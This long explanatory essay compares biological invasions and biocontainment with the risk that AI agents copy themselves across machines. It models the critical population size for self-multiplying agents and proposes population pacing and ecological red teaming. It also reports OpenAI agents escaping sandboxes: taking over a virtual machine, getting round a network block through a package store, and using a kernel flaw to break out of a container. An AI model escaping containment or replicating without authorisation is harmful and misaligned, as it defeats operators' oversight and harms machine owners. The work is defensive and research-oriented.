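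Invasive species have contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. Islands account for 90% of the extinctions that Roy and colleagues attribute mainly to invasive species.

Invasions cost the world an estimated total of more than $423 billion in 2019. Only 8% of that was spending on management, and nearly all the rest was damage to things people depend on, such as food supplies. The estimated cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970, although better record-keeping may account for some of the rise.

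Newer estimates differ widely because most countries have no cost data for most species. *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) uses the known costs of 162 species to estimate what the same species cost elsewhere. China Daily's *Invasive species cause damages worth trillions* (2025) reports the result as about $35 billion a year since 1960, or more than $2.2 trillion in all, which is 17 times earlier estimates. The annual figure is well below the IPBES figure, but it covers few species and averages over decades when there were fewer invasions. *Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions* covers 1,419 species and estimates $10.3 trillion for 1970 to 2020, or roughly $200 billion a year.

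Most of the 37,000 established species have no record of doing harm, and many may never do any. But the spongy moth also had no record of harm in America in 1879, ten years after its escape. Roy and colleagues expect established species to keep spreading even if people never introduce another one. Ecologists call this future spread an invasion debt. They cannot say how large it is because they cannot tell which of the species with no record of harm will spread.

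## When a population of agents would grow or die out

A population grows if it gains members faster than it loses them. Ecologists have simple equations for this, which Crawley and Tanaka (2026) adapted to AI in *Ecology of AI Agents*. The equations show how much the outcome depends on each rate, but they cannot predict whether real agents would establish themselves, because nobody has measured those rates.

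### Bad luck among a few founders

Suppose a few unauthorised copies of an agent are running on other people's machines. Each copy makes new copies at an average rate b, and the owners delete each copy at an average rate d. If b is greater than d, the population grows on average, but it can still die out because a copy may be deleted before it makes another.

Let x be the probability that one founder's line eventually dies out. Either the owner deletes the founder first, with probability d/(b + d), or the founder makes a copy first, with probability b/(b + d). A deletion ends the line. After a copy there are two lines, and both die out with probability x². So:

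x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b, and the smaller one is the true probability. If n founders act independently, all their lines die out with probability (d/b)^n. The chance that the population establishes itself is therefore:

1 − (d/b)^n

If each agent makes copies at an average rate of b = 1.1 a week and is removed at a rate of d = 1 a week, a population that starts with one agent has about a 9% chance of never dying out. The chance is 61% with ten founders and 99% with fifty. If d is at least as high as b, the population eventually dies out, however many founders it had.

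The same mathematics describes a gambler who plays until the money runs out. Curtis, Allen and colleagues (2026) apply it to bacteria in *Probability, parameters, and duration of immigration and extinction in microbial communities*. A dose of about a million *Salmonella* bacteria infects half of the people exposed to it. The formula then implies about 0.9999993 deaths for each birth. When births exceed deaths by so little, a population needs a huge number of founders to have a good chance of surviving.

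*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* attributes the advantage of large releases partly to accidents and partly to Allee effects. The founder formula covers accidents but leaves out Allee effects, because it treats b and d as the same whether a population has three members or three thousand.

### The Allee effect

In an Allee effect, individuals do better when there are more of them. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague, Bowen, published a well-known experiment in which they put goldfish in water poisoned with fine particles of silver. They kept seventy fish alone in a litre each and another seventy in groups of ten, with one litre per group. The lone fish survived for 182 minutes on average and the grouped fish for 507.

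Allee (1938), in *The Social Life of Animals*, explains why fish in groups withstood silver poisoning better than fish alone. The fish gave off slime that turned much of the silver into a less toxic form, and each group shared a dose that would easily have killed any one of its members alone. When a group of ten got ten times as much silver as a lone fish, most or all of the advantage disappeared.

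All the goldfish died, so the experiment could not show whether numbers help a population to grow. Allee's book has a better example. Bacteria placed singly on a jelly containing gentian violet, a dye that poisons them, failed to grow. They grew steadily only when researchers put at least thirty together. Thirty bacteria could neutralise at least 200 times as much poison as one.

Allee never defined the Allee effect himself, according to *Optimal dispersal in ecological dynamics with Allee effect in metapopulations*. Ecologists now distinguish a weak form, in which a small population grows, but more slowly than a larger one, from a strong form, in which a population below a critical size shrinks.

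A steady loss can turn a weak Allee effect into a strong one. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* models microbes that feed one another in a laboratory vessel. Even a sparse culture grows if nothing flows out, but if a pump continually washes out a fixed share, only a dense culture survives.

Ecologists disagree about how easy Allee effects are to find. In *The Allure of the Few*, Brook (2008) reviews a standard book that describes them as nearly universal, but he thinks the book's weakest part is its account of how to detect them in data. Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) say in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* that researchers have measured few of them in nature.

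Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, used American records from 1996 to 2008 and found that a patch of spongy moths had to cover a minimum area to persist. A strong Allee effect can also slow an invasion, because the few individuals that travel far ahead tend to die out. Biologists have considered using such thresholds to contain gene-edited species.

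### How collaboration creates a critical size

Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard University and NTT Research, asked whether collaboration could give AI agents a strong Allee effect. They count only active systems that can help add others to the population. A lead agent and the helpers it directs count as one member, and stolen weights that nobody is running are not counted. New members can be new copies or existing agents that current members recruit.

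Their simpler model has agents working alone. Time passes in rounds, each as long as an average attempt to add members. In each round, every one of the N agents makes its own attempt, which succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) agents on average, and the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members. It therefore gains κqN agents and loses μN, so its average change per round is:

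N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ, whatever its size. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, q has to exceed 20%. At a success rate of 5%, a population of ten agents will shrink, and so will a population of ten thousand, which gains 250 members per round and loses 1,000.

In the collaborative model, the agents make one joint attempt per round. It succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds κN agents. The average change per round becomes:

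N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If larger groups succeed more often, p(N) can be below μ/κ for a small group and above it for a large group of the same agents. The size at which p(N) equals μ/κ is the critical population size. A population can cross this size and start to grow without any agent becoming more capable.

To say how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that each level multiplies the work needed. Ten times as much work therefore always cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion. If the work a group can do is proportional to its size, the result is a power law:

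p(N) = 1 − (1 − p1)N^(−s)

Here p1 is the success rate of a single agent, and s measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. (Crawley and Tanaka write s as β and call it the collaboration gain.) Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N = [(1 − p1)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/s)

### A worked example

In the table, κ is still 0.5, and p1 and s are both 0.05. These values are only illustrative. The table shows what happens in an average round when the population loses 10% of its members and when it loses 20%.

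| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Average gain | Loss at μ = 0.1 | Loss at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 | 20% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 25% | 12.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 164 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 2,003 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

When μ is 0.1, the critical size is about 31 agents. When μ is 0.2, it rises to about 9,800, because the joint attempt has to succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%, and doubling the number of agents cuts the chance of failure by only about 3%. When μ is 0.3, the critical size is about 33 million. If μ reaches 0.5, no population can grow, because even if every attempt succeeded, the population would add no more agents than it loses.

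Defenders who find agents twice as fast would therefore gain far more than a factor of two. But if μ fell by half, the critical size would drop to about three. A better model would also lower it. If a single agent succeeded 10% of the time instead of 5%, the critical size would be about 11 instead of 31, and above 20% even one agent would multiply on average.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents. At that size, the joint attempt succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20%, and s is 0.035. The laboratory would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model is safe in any number, although a population of more than about 463 agents would grow.

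The critical size is also a less sharp threshold than it appears in the equation, because the equation describes averages. In the worked example, the 40 agents are above the critical size of 31. But each joint attempt succeeds or fails for all of them, and they have about an even chance of failing three times in a row, which would leave about 29 agents, fewer than the critical size.

### Whether larger groups succeed more often

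Nobody has published measurements of how often groups of different sizes manage to add new agents, so the evidence comes from other tasks. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how well groups of agents could rebuild large programs within six hours. On pandoc, a document converter, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests and a version by 1,024 agents passed 55%. Across five programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average from 19% to 29%. These results correspond to an s of roughly 0.03 to 0.06. However, the tests gave credit for partly working programs, whereas a break-in has to be completed to add any agents.

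OpenAI has published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents writing attacks on known software flaws, which is closer to the task that matters. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results and got values of s from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI allowed. In the worked example, those values would put the critical size between about 12 and 970 agents. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extending the curves to larger populations.

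Adding agents can also make performance worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams ranged from 81% better than single agents, on financial analysis that splits easily into parts, to 70% worse, on planning in which each step depends on the last. Teams helped less when the single agent was already good. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability tested. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that when the number of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 10 to 20, completed tasks rose from 103 to 187, but efficiency fell from 95% to 47%.

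Agents can fairly easily divide the search for a way into a network, since each can try a different machine. Installing a model once inside is more sequential, so extra agents may not help much. A single value of s for the whole job is therefore a rough simplification.

### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes that each agent has the same risk of removal regardless of how many agents there are. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ rise with N, since defenders may notice a larger group more easily, but they do not work through the case. Suppose the loss rate in the worked example starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point for every 100 agents. The population then grows only if it has between about 38 and 530 members. Above 530 it shrinks, so it would settle near that size instead of growing without limit. If the rate rises by two points per 100 agents, the range narrows to between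 about 54 and 150. At three points, no population can grow.

It is uncertain whether large groups are easier to detect. At OpenAI, heavy use of the package store revealed one intrusion, but the large group on the later message board went unnoticed for days.

The model also assumes unlimited resources. Real agents would run short of machines with GPUs, and κ would fall as a result. Halving κ in the worked example has the same effect on the critical size as doubling μ. Scarcity would eventually stop any growing population, though perhaps only after it had taken over many machines.

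A more doubtful assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the population. This makes sense if one discovery, such as a password that works on a whole cluster, lets every member start copies at once, but much less so if each machine needs its own break-in. If a success in the worked example always added ten agents, however many took part, even a single agent would multiply on average, but the population would level off at about 18. There would be no critical size and no takeoff. The worm that Guan and colleagues built had to find each machine's weakness separately, so it resembles this case more than the collaborative model.

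Finally, agents in a group may limit one another's work. Crawley and Tanaka modify their example of 463 agents to include a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel, that makes the group's useful work level off at a scale of about 1,500 agents. The critical size rises to about 550, and if s is below about 0.026, the population doesn't grow at any size. If crowding reduces the useful work instead of making it level off, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. But agents could avoid the upper limit by splitting into separate groups or leaving some members idle.

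### Population pacing and ecological red teaming

Crawley and Tanaka propose a method they call population pacing, in which developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure at each step how the group's hacking ability changes. Developers would then estimate the critical size and keep deployments below it. They would have to repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable agents lower the critical size.

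The measurements would come from a proposed method called ecological red teaming. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Existing work on groups of agents, such as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), looks for failures like collusion and sabotage among a fixed number of agents. Ecological red teaming would test whether the number of agents could grow.

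Testers could measure p(N) in a laboratory, but they would need many complete attempts at several group sizes. If they knew everything in the worked example except s and let a group of 16 agents try 100 times, they should see about 17 successes. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 25%, and the critical size could be anywhere from 8 to 6,700 agents. Testing larger groups would narrow the range, but Crawley and Tanaka admit that this is expensive. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on hacking only cover groups of up to 16.

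The other two rates depend on the outside world. The number of agents each success adds depends on how many suitable machines are poorly protected, and the loss rate depends on how quickly their owners notice. A sealed test network contains only the machines and defenders that testers put there. A developer could measure how fast its own staff find and stop agents planted on its network, but this would reveal little about how fast a hospital or university would do so.

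It is also unclear which agents to count. Of the agents OpenAI launched in July, only those that joined in would belong to the model's population. Counting every deployed agent would make the limit stricter than necessary, while counting only a developer's own agents could make it too loose, because those agents might recruit other companies' agents. The equations also leave out new agents that an operator keeps launching, which could sustain a shrinking population or push it past the critical size.

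Increasing the number of agents gradually could still be useful without a reliable figure for the critical size. If a group's success at breaking into machines rises sharply between 16 agents and 64, a developer has good reason not to jump to 10,000. But each test would gather many capable agents and encourage them to work out how to multiply, so the testers would first need an environment that the agents could not escape.

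## How biologists test and limit deliberate releases

Biologists have the same difficulty: the most informative way to test whether an organism will spread is to release it, but they may be unable to get it back. Their longest experience with this is in biological control, the use of one organism to reduce the numbers of another. Some of the organisms were tested for years before release and others not at all.

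### Cane toads in Queensland

In the early 1930s, beetles were destroying sugar cane in Queensland. Their grubs lived in the soil and ate the roots. At a 1932 conference in Puerto Rico, Raquel Dexter presented evidence that the island's introduced toads fed largely on its cane beetles. Arthur Bell, a plant pathologist at Queensland's sugar research bureau, attended and reported her findings at home.

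According to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, the entomologist Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935, and all but one survived the journey. They bred so fast in an enclosure near Gordonvale that 2,400 toads were ready for release on 19 August. The enclosure would have been a good place for experiments, but according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, nobody had studied how the toads might affect the environment.

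Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, was the only opponent to speak publicly. He warned that the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* quotes the eminent scientists who called his fears "radical and biologically impossible". The federal government banned further releases, but thousands of toads were already loose. Queensland's premier and agriculture minister objected, and the prime minister lifted the ban a few months later, according to the State Library of Queensland.

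The toads did little for the sugar growers. Queensland's beetles belonged to different species from Puerto Rico's, and toads on the ground could not reach them. The toads ate other insects instead, poisoned native predators that tried to eat them, and spread across northern Australia. Dexter's evidence may have been good for Puerto Rico, but a few toads in a cage with Queensland cane and beetles would probably have shown that it did not apply in Queensland.

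### Testing what an insect will eat

Australia already had a better example to follow in the South American moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*. Before releasing it against prickly pear cactus in 1926, scientists checked in quarantine that its caterpillars would not live on crops. According to The Conversation, the moth's success strengthened the belief that biological control would also rescue the sugar industry. That belief helped the case for the cane toad, which did not go through the same tests.

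Biologists call this kind of check a host-range test. In 1974, the entomologist A. J. Wapshere set out the usual way of choosing which plants to test. Researchers start with the target weed's closest relatives, then test more distant ones, first in the same genus, then in the same family and beyond, until they reach plants that the insect will not use. This works because most plant-eating insects are specialists, and a specialist that switches plants usually switches to a related one. Wapshere also advised testing crops if there was a particular reason to worry about them.

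In the harshest version, researchers shut newly hatched larvae in with a single kind of plant, so they must eat it or starve. If some grow into adults, the researchers may then offer a choice of plants or repeat the test outdoors where the insect is native. They need these further tests because a caged insect will often eat a plant it would ignore in the wild. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* mentions many biological control agents that have worked safely for decades but would not pass today's requirements. Rejecting a safe insect lets the weed keep spreading.

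Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, reviewed 512 organisms released to control weeds. They found no known effect on other plants for 469 of them. Another 39 damaged other plants, but not enough to reduce their numbers. Only four, or 0.8%, harmed populations of other plants. All four were insects that attacked cacti or thistles closely related to the target, and researchers using Wapshere's method test such close relatives first.

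The true rate of harm is probably a little higher than 0.8%. Most programmes never checked for damage after the release, although Suckling and Sforza think people would have noticed a serious decline. Many of the 512 agents failed to establish, so they had no chance to do harm. The review cites an older estimate that 61% established, which would make the rate among established agents about 1.3%. The 0.8% figure also covers only weed control, so it leaves out animals released to control other animals, such as the cane toad.

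One of the four, the weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, caused trouble that better testing would not have prevented. American officials released it against weedy thistles in 1969, after tests had correctly shown that it was safe for crops. It went on to attack native thistles, which Suckling and Sforza say was foreseeable. But officials in the 1960s cared a great deal about grazing land and very little about native thistles, so they had asked whether the weevil would hurt farmers.

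### A moth that was safe in Australia

Prickly pear, which settlers had brought to Australia, covered about 24 million hectares by the 1920s, and many landowners left. *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia* reports that people released about 2.2 billion *Cactoblastis* eggs between 1927 and 1931. The caterpillars, which hollow out the cactus's fleshy pads, cleared nearly all of the infested land.

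Cacti are native only to the Americas, so an insect that ate only cacti had no native plants to harm in Australia. According to *Global Actions for Managing Cactus Invasions*, there is no record of any agent released against cacti harming other plants outside the Americas.

In 1957 people took the cactus moth to the Caribbean island of Nevis to help cattle owners, who wanted fewer cacti, including native ones. The moth had reached Florida by 1989, and nobody is sure whether it flew there or arrived with traded plants. *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* describes its later spread west to Texas and north to North Carolina. In Florida it threatens *Opuntia spinosissima*, one of the rarest plants in North America, and Suckling and Sforza list about 87 native cactus species it is likely to attack. Mexico has the most to lose, with more than 3 million hectares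 of wild prickly pear and a crop worth over $100 million a year. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* recounts how Mexico has already had to eradicate the moth from two islands.

The damage may be uneven. Fifty years after the release on Nevis, researchers found that no cactus species had died out there or on neighbouring St Kitts.

The moth's diet was the same in Queensland and in Florida. A host-range test identifies the plants an insect can live on, but somebody still has to check which of them grow in each place the insect might reach. For the release on Nevis, that check should have included countries whose governments had no say in the decision. Researchers are studying a parasitic wasp as a possible control for the moth, and they will have to test whether it also attacks North America's native moths.

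### Screening plants at the border

Most plants that become weeds are imported deliberately. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) reports that about two-thirds of the introduced plants established in Australia were brought in for gardens or farms. A government can therefore assess each new species before allowing it to be imported.

Until the late 1990s, Australia kept a list of prohibited plants and admitted everything else, including species that had never caused trouble anywhere. After a review in 1996, the government reversed the rule and now admits only plants on a permitted list. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) system* also describes a loophole in the permitted list, which named whole genera. Listing the genus of one familiar garden plant could therefore admit all its untested relatives. By the end of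 2006, officials had replaced 2,913 genus entries with the names of species already in the country.

To add a new plant species to the list, an assessor answers up to 49 questions about where it grows, how it reproduces and whether it has been a weed elsewhere. Under the cut-offs in *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator*, the assessor accepts a plant that scores below 1, rejects one that scores above 6 and studies anything in between more closely. In tests, the system rejected an average of 90% of known invasive species and accepted 70% of known harmless ones.

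Those figures overstate how well the test works in practice, because most plants are harmless. Suppose importers propose 1,000 species, 20 of which (2%) would become pests, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the pests and 90% of the harmless species.

| | Would become pests | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Accepted | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 rejected species, or 16%, are pests, so a plant that fails the test is probably harmless. This is the base-rate problem. When something is rare, even an accurate test for it gives mostly false alarms. The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of the species are future pests. If 10% were, half of the rejected species would be pests. Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung found that results from the Australian system also depend heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows well.

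*Weed risk assessment* concludes from this and other problems that such systems are usually not accurate enough. The table also supports a more favourable reading, because the test reduces the number of pests admitted from 20 among 1,000 species to 2 among 884. Rejecting all 116 species turns away 98 harmless plants to stop 18 pests, which is worthwhile if a pest costs more than about five times what a harmless plant is worth. A bad weed can cost far more than that. Caley and colleagues thought that Australia's strict cut-offs made sense if admitting a weed is very expensive, and one economic analysis put the savings at up to A$1.8 billion over 50 years.

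Even the 90% figure may be too high. Lonsdale points out that researchers often tested screening systems on notorious weeds, which the people answering the questions already knew to be weeds. Those people also described the plants as they grow after invading, when many are bigger and more vigorous than at home. An assessor wouldn't know either of these things about a new plant.

### From the laboratory to the field

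A questionnaire is enough to assess a garden shrub, but an organism engineered to change a wild population also needs to be tested. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes sets out four phases. Researchers begin with laboratory colonies and small cages, then move to large cages that imitate outdoor conditions or to a small release at an isolated site. In the third phase, they make larger open releases and measure whether fewer people catch the disease. The fourth phase is long-term monitoring, if health authorities adopt the mosquitoes. Before each new phase, the researchers and regulators decide whether the results justify continuing.

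A study in Djibouti will assess over three years whether genetically modified mosquitoes can reduce malaria, and its findings will help in planning larger studies, according to *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, October 2026).

Testing in stages only helps if each stage resembles the next closely enough. Australian scientists released the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, in several field trials before 1950, and it hardly spread. Those trials were in very dry country, where *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains there were no mosquitoes to carry the virus. When scientists repeated the trials in wetter places, the virus escaped from one or more sites in December 1950 and spread across vast areas of south-eastern Australia in a single summer.

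### Two trials that got out

In 1995 Australian scientists were testing another rabbit virus, then called rabbit calicivirus, in pens on Wardang Island, off South Australia. To contain it, they relied on fences, a quarantine area and about three kilometres of sea. They had also prepared a plan, Operation Garter, for an outbreak on the mainland.

According to the reconstruction in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, the virus began to spread between pens on 23 September, and a rabbit outside the quarantine area probably caught it the next day. The virus is thought to have reached the coast by 1 October, but nobody confirmed a dead rabbit there until the 12th. By 22 October at the latest, it had reached two places more than 300 kilometres from the island, probably carried by flies on the wind. The responders were therefore at least eleven days behind from the start, and Operation Garter failed.

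Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, describes how a farmer allegedly smuggled the virus into New Zealand in 1997. Instead of helping the government control the outbreak, other farmers reportedly put infected rabbits through kitchen blenders to spread the virus. The virus did what its supporters wanted, so its spread was a failure of containment more than of safety. But Australia lost the chance to decide whether to release it, because the virus had already spread widely there before the country approved it in 1996.

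In Oregon, an engineered grass escaped from its test fields into the surrounding district. The Scotts Company had engineered creeping bentgrass, intended for golf courses, to survive the common weedkiller glyphosate. In 2002 growers planted about 160 hectares of it in a special control area in the centre of the state, well away from Oregon's main grass-seed farms. Watrud and colleagues (2004) found that its pollen had fertilised other bentgrass plants as far as 21 kilometres away. Wind also scattered the tiny seeds.

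The growers took the fields out of production in 2003, and Scotts tried to remove the escaped plants. Three years later, Zapiola and colleagues (2008) tested bentgrass growing wild in the district and found that 62% of it was resistant. The distance around the fields would have been enough for many crops, but bentgrass is a perennial with wind-blown pollen and wild relatives nearby. Anyone clearing it could also no longer use the usual weedkiller.

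### Limits built into the organism

Because fences and distance fail, biologists also try to make organisms that cannot persist if they escape. The simplest way is to release sterile ones. A male fly sterilised by radiation can mate with wild females but leaves no young, so the release ends when the flies die. Governments also use sterile insects to eradicate pests. The drawback is that someone has to keep a factory running and release more flies every week.

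Microbes reproduce by dividing, so biologists cannot limit them this way. Instead, they can make the microbes depend on a nutrient. Early designs used a natural nutrient that the bacteria could not make, but the bacteria could sometimes find it in soil or get it from other microbes. In 2015, two American teams redesigned essential proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* so that they worked only with an amino acid that does not occur in nature.

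Both teams then withheld the amino acid and looked for survivors. Rovner and colleagues (2015) found none among about 100 billion cells of their best strains, which put the escape rate below about 5 in a trillion. Mandell and colleagues (2015) got below about 2 in a trillion. Both results are far better than the usual American standard of 1 in 100 million. But the number of survivors also depends on the number of organisms. An industrial tank of 10,000 litres can hold around 10 million billion bacteria, and at 5 in a trillion, 50,000 of them would survive.

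### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to more than half. The common design uses CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. In an animal with one drive copy and one ordinary copy, the drive cuts the ordinary copy, and the cell may repair the cut by copying the drive into the gap. If the drive is copied this way with probability P, the share of offspring that inherit it rises from 1/2 to (1 + P)/2.

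While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has only one copy of it. If a carrier has f times as many offspring as other animals, the number of copies therefore changes in each generation by a factor of:

f(1 + P)

A gene drive spreads if its carriers' relative number of offspring, multiplied by one plus the rate at which the drive gets copied, is above 1. Suppose carriers have 10% fewer offspring and the drive gets copied half the time. The result is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the drive spreads even though it harms the animals that have it.

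When the repair goes wrong, it usually leaves a gene that the drive can no longer cut. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used simulations with the values above to test whether this resistance would stop an escaped drive, as some researchers had suggested. Resistance kept the drive from taking over completely, but releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that it would invade a population of 500. In another simulation, they linked five populations of 100 animals and released 15 carriers in one. Even one migrant every two generations made the drive's escape almost certain. These results apply to drives that alter a population. A drive meant to destroy one might wipe out its carriers before any left.

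A daisy-chain gene drive is meant to run out. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (Noble, Min and colleagues, 2019) splits the drive into separate parts, say C, B and A. C makes B spread, and B makes A, the change the scientists want, spread. Nothing makes C spread, and it slowly disappears because it is slightly harmful to the organisms that carry it. Without C, B disappears too, and finally A does.

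Noble and colleagues simulated five populations in a row, with 1% of animals moving between neighbours in each generation. The daisy-chain drive took over the first population almost completely. Element A peaked at about 80% in the second population and 20% in the third, and was negligible in the last two. An ordinary drive took over all five. A daisy chain therefore limits how far a change travels, but the change could still become common in a neighbouring country.

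The drive could also spread without limit if a rare rearrangement of DNA moved the right piece of C or B further down the chain. The parts could then form a self-sustaining loop, which Noble and colleagues call a daisy necklace. They designed DNA sequences different enough from one another to make this unlikely, but those sequences still need testing in large animal populations.

Other gene drives spread only above a minimum share of the population. Below this threshold they die out, much as a small population does under a strong Allee effect. Xu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, simulated three such drives, with thresholds of 4.6%, 18% and 61%. Each drive breaks an essential gene and supplies a working replacement, so offspring with only broken copies die.

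The first two drives usually spread through open country from where they started, although a steep enough rise in population density could stop them. Their thresholds were below 50%, so they could advance where carriers met ordinary animals. The 61% drive retreated at such boundaries. Thresholds were also lower in species whose parents look after a few young, because when some of a litter die, the survivors get more food. A drive that is safe in mosquitoes could therefore be more invasive in mice.

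Biologists are also combining these limits and devising new ones. *Modelling daisy quorum drive* (de Haas, Kläy and colleagues, 2024) describes a daisy chain that turns into a high-threshold drive as it runs down. A small release could start it, but it would not easily spread into new populations. *Y-linked editors for invasive rodent control* (2026) simulated mice carrying a damaging gene on the Y chromosome that did not increase its own inheritance. The gene eliminated the mice on a target island, and few carriers appeared in four linked populations, whereas self-sustaining drives spread through all five.

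### Whether a gene drive can have a field trial

Almost everything known about how gene drives spread comes from cage experiments and computer models. In *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?* (2025), Lanzaro and Kormos argued for small field trials soon, regulated by the country that hosts them. They complained that groups holding long discussions of risk and global rules were treating a small trial like a full release. Their group at the University of California has chosen Príncipe, an island off West Africa, as a candidate site. *ASCENT*, a paper from July 2026, describes a release there as potentially the first field release of mosquitoes with a CRISPR drive.

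Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, also wants trials, but only of drives that fade out. He argues that releasing a drive that spreads by itself "isn't a trial – it's deployment", because one pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry it past any barrier. He also warns that people will move organisms on purpose, citing the rabbit virus in New Zealand.

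Lanzaro and Kormos replied that genetic studies show the island mosquitoes to be isolated even from neighbouring islands. They also objected that a trial of a fading drive would teach little about the drive that Africa needs, because a fading drive requires constant new releases and would cost too much. This second objection is strong and resembles the lesson of the dry-country rabbit trials. Their argument about smuggling was less convincing. They doubted that opponents of genetic engineering would spread engineered mosquitoes, but the New Zealand farmers smuggled the virus because they wanted it, and people who have lost children to malaria might well want the mosquitoes.

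Lanzaro and Kormos add, correctly, that a smuggler could just as easily take a fading drive, but a fading drive would die out. Príncipe is much further from the mainland than Wardang Island, so an accidental crossing is less likely. If someone carried mosquitoes across, the simulations suggest quite a small number might be enough.

### Practices with a possible software counterpart

- A permitted list of species corresponds to a list of the only sites and services an agent may contact, with no entries as broad as a whole genus.
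- Testing a weed's closest relatives first corresponds to checking what an agent does to the systems nearest its scope, such as other customers' accounts.
- Checking an insect again for each new region corresponds to retesting an agent before connecting it to a new network or new tools.
- Moving from laboratory to cage to field corresponds to the staged release of AI models.
- Sterile insects correspond to agents that have no means of starting other agents.
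- A synthetic nutrient corresponds to a short-lived credential that only the operator can renew, and without which the agent stops.
- A daisy chain corresponds to a rule that each helper agent may start fewer generations of helpers than the agent that started it.
- A threshold drive corresponds to keeping groups of agents too small to multiply.

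## Boundaries set before an agent runs

Making an organism depend on something found only in a laboratory has an early parallel in software. In 1990 Thomas Ray, an American tropical ecologist, built Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for memory. Their common ancestor was 80 instructions long. Mutation soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which could not copy themselves alone and used their neighbours' copying code.

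Ray ran the Tierra programs on a virtual computer, one that exists only as software, and gave it an instruction language that no real processor could execute. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he pointed out that a Tierra program would be data on any other machine, as harmless as a word-processing file.

He could keep the boundary that strict because his programs had no work to do outside it. An agent is useful because it writes commands that ordinary computers carry out, so its operator has to let some commands through. No single barrier has proved reliable enough for this, so operators use several layers.

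### Isolating the machine

An agent's commands can run on a different computer from the model that writes them. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes testing software that stays outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands. If the agent wrecks the sandbox, the tester discards that sandbox and starts another.

The strength of a sandbox depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, because code that takes over the kernel controls everything else on the machine. An ordinary container, the most common kind of sandbox, separates programs from one another but lets them share a kernel. *Isolation Levels*, a guide to METR's testing software, lists stronger kinds. One uses gVisor, a program that stands in for the kernel so that the agent's commands never reach the real one directly. Another is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

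OpenAI's agents got past these boundaries more than once in July. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package store instead. On July 19, other agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on.

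Stronger isolation makes some work slower or impossible. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can give an agent a GPU, so an agent that needs one gets an ordinary container. One microVM setting records each program before it starts. In a simple test, this cut the number of programs started per second from about 410 to 35.

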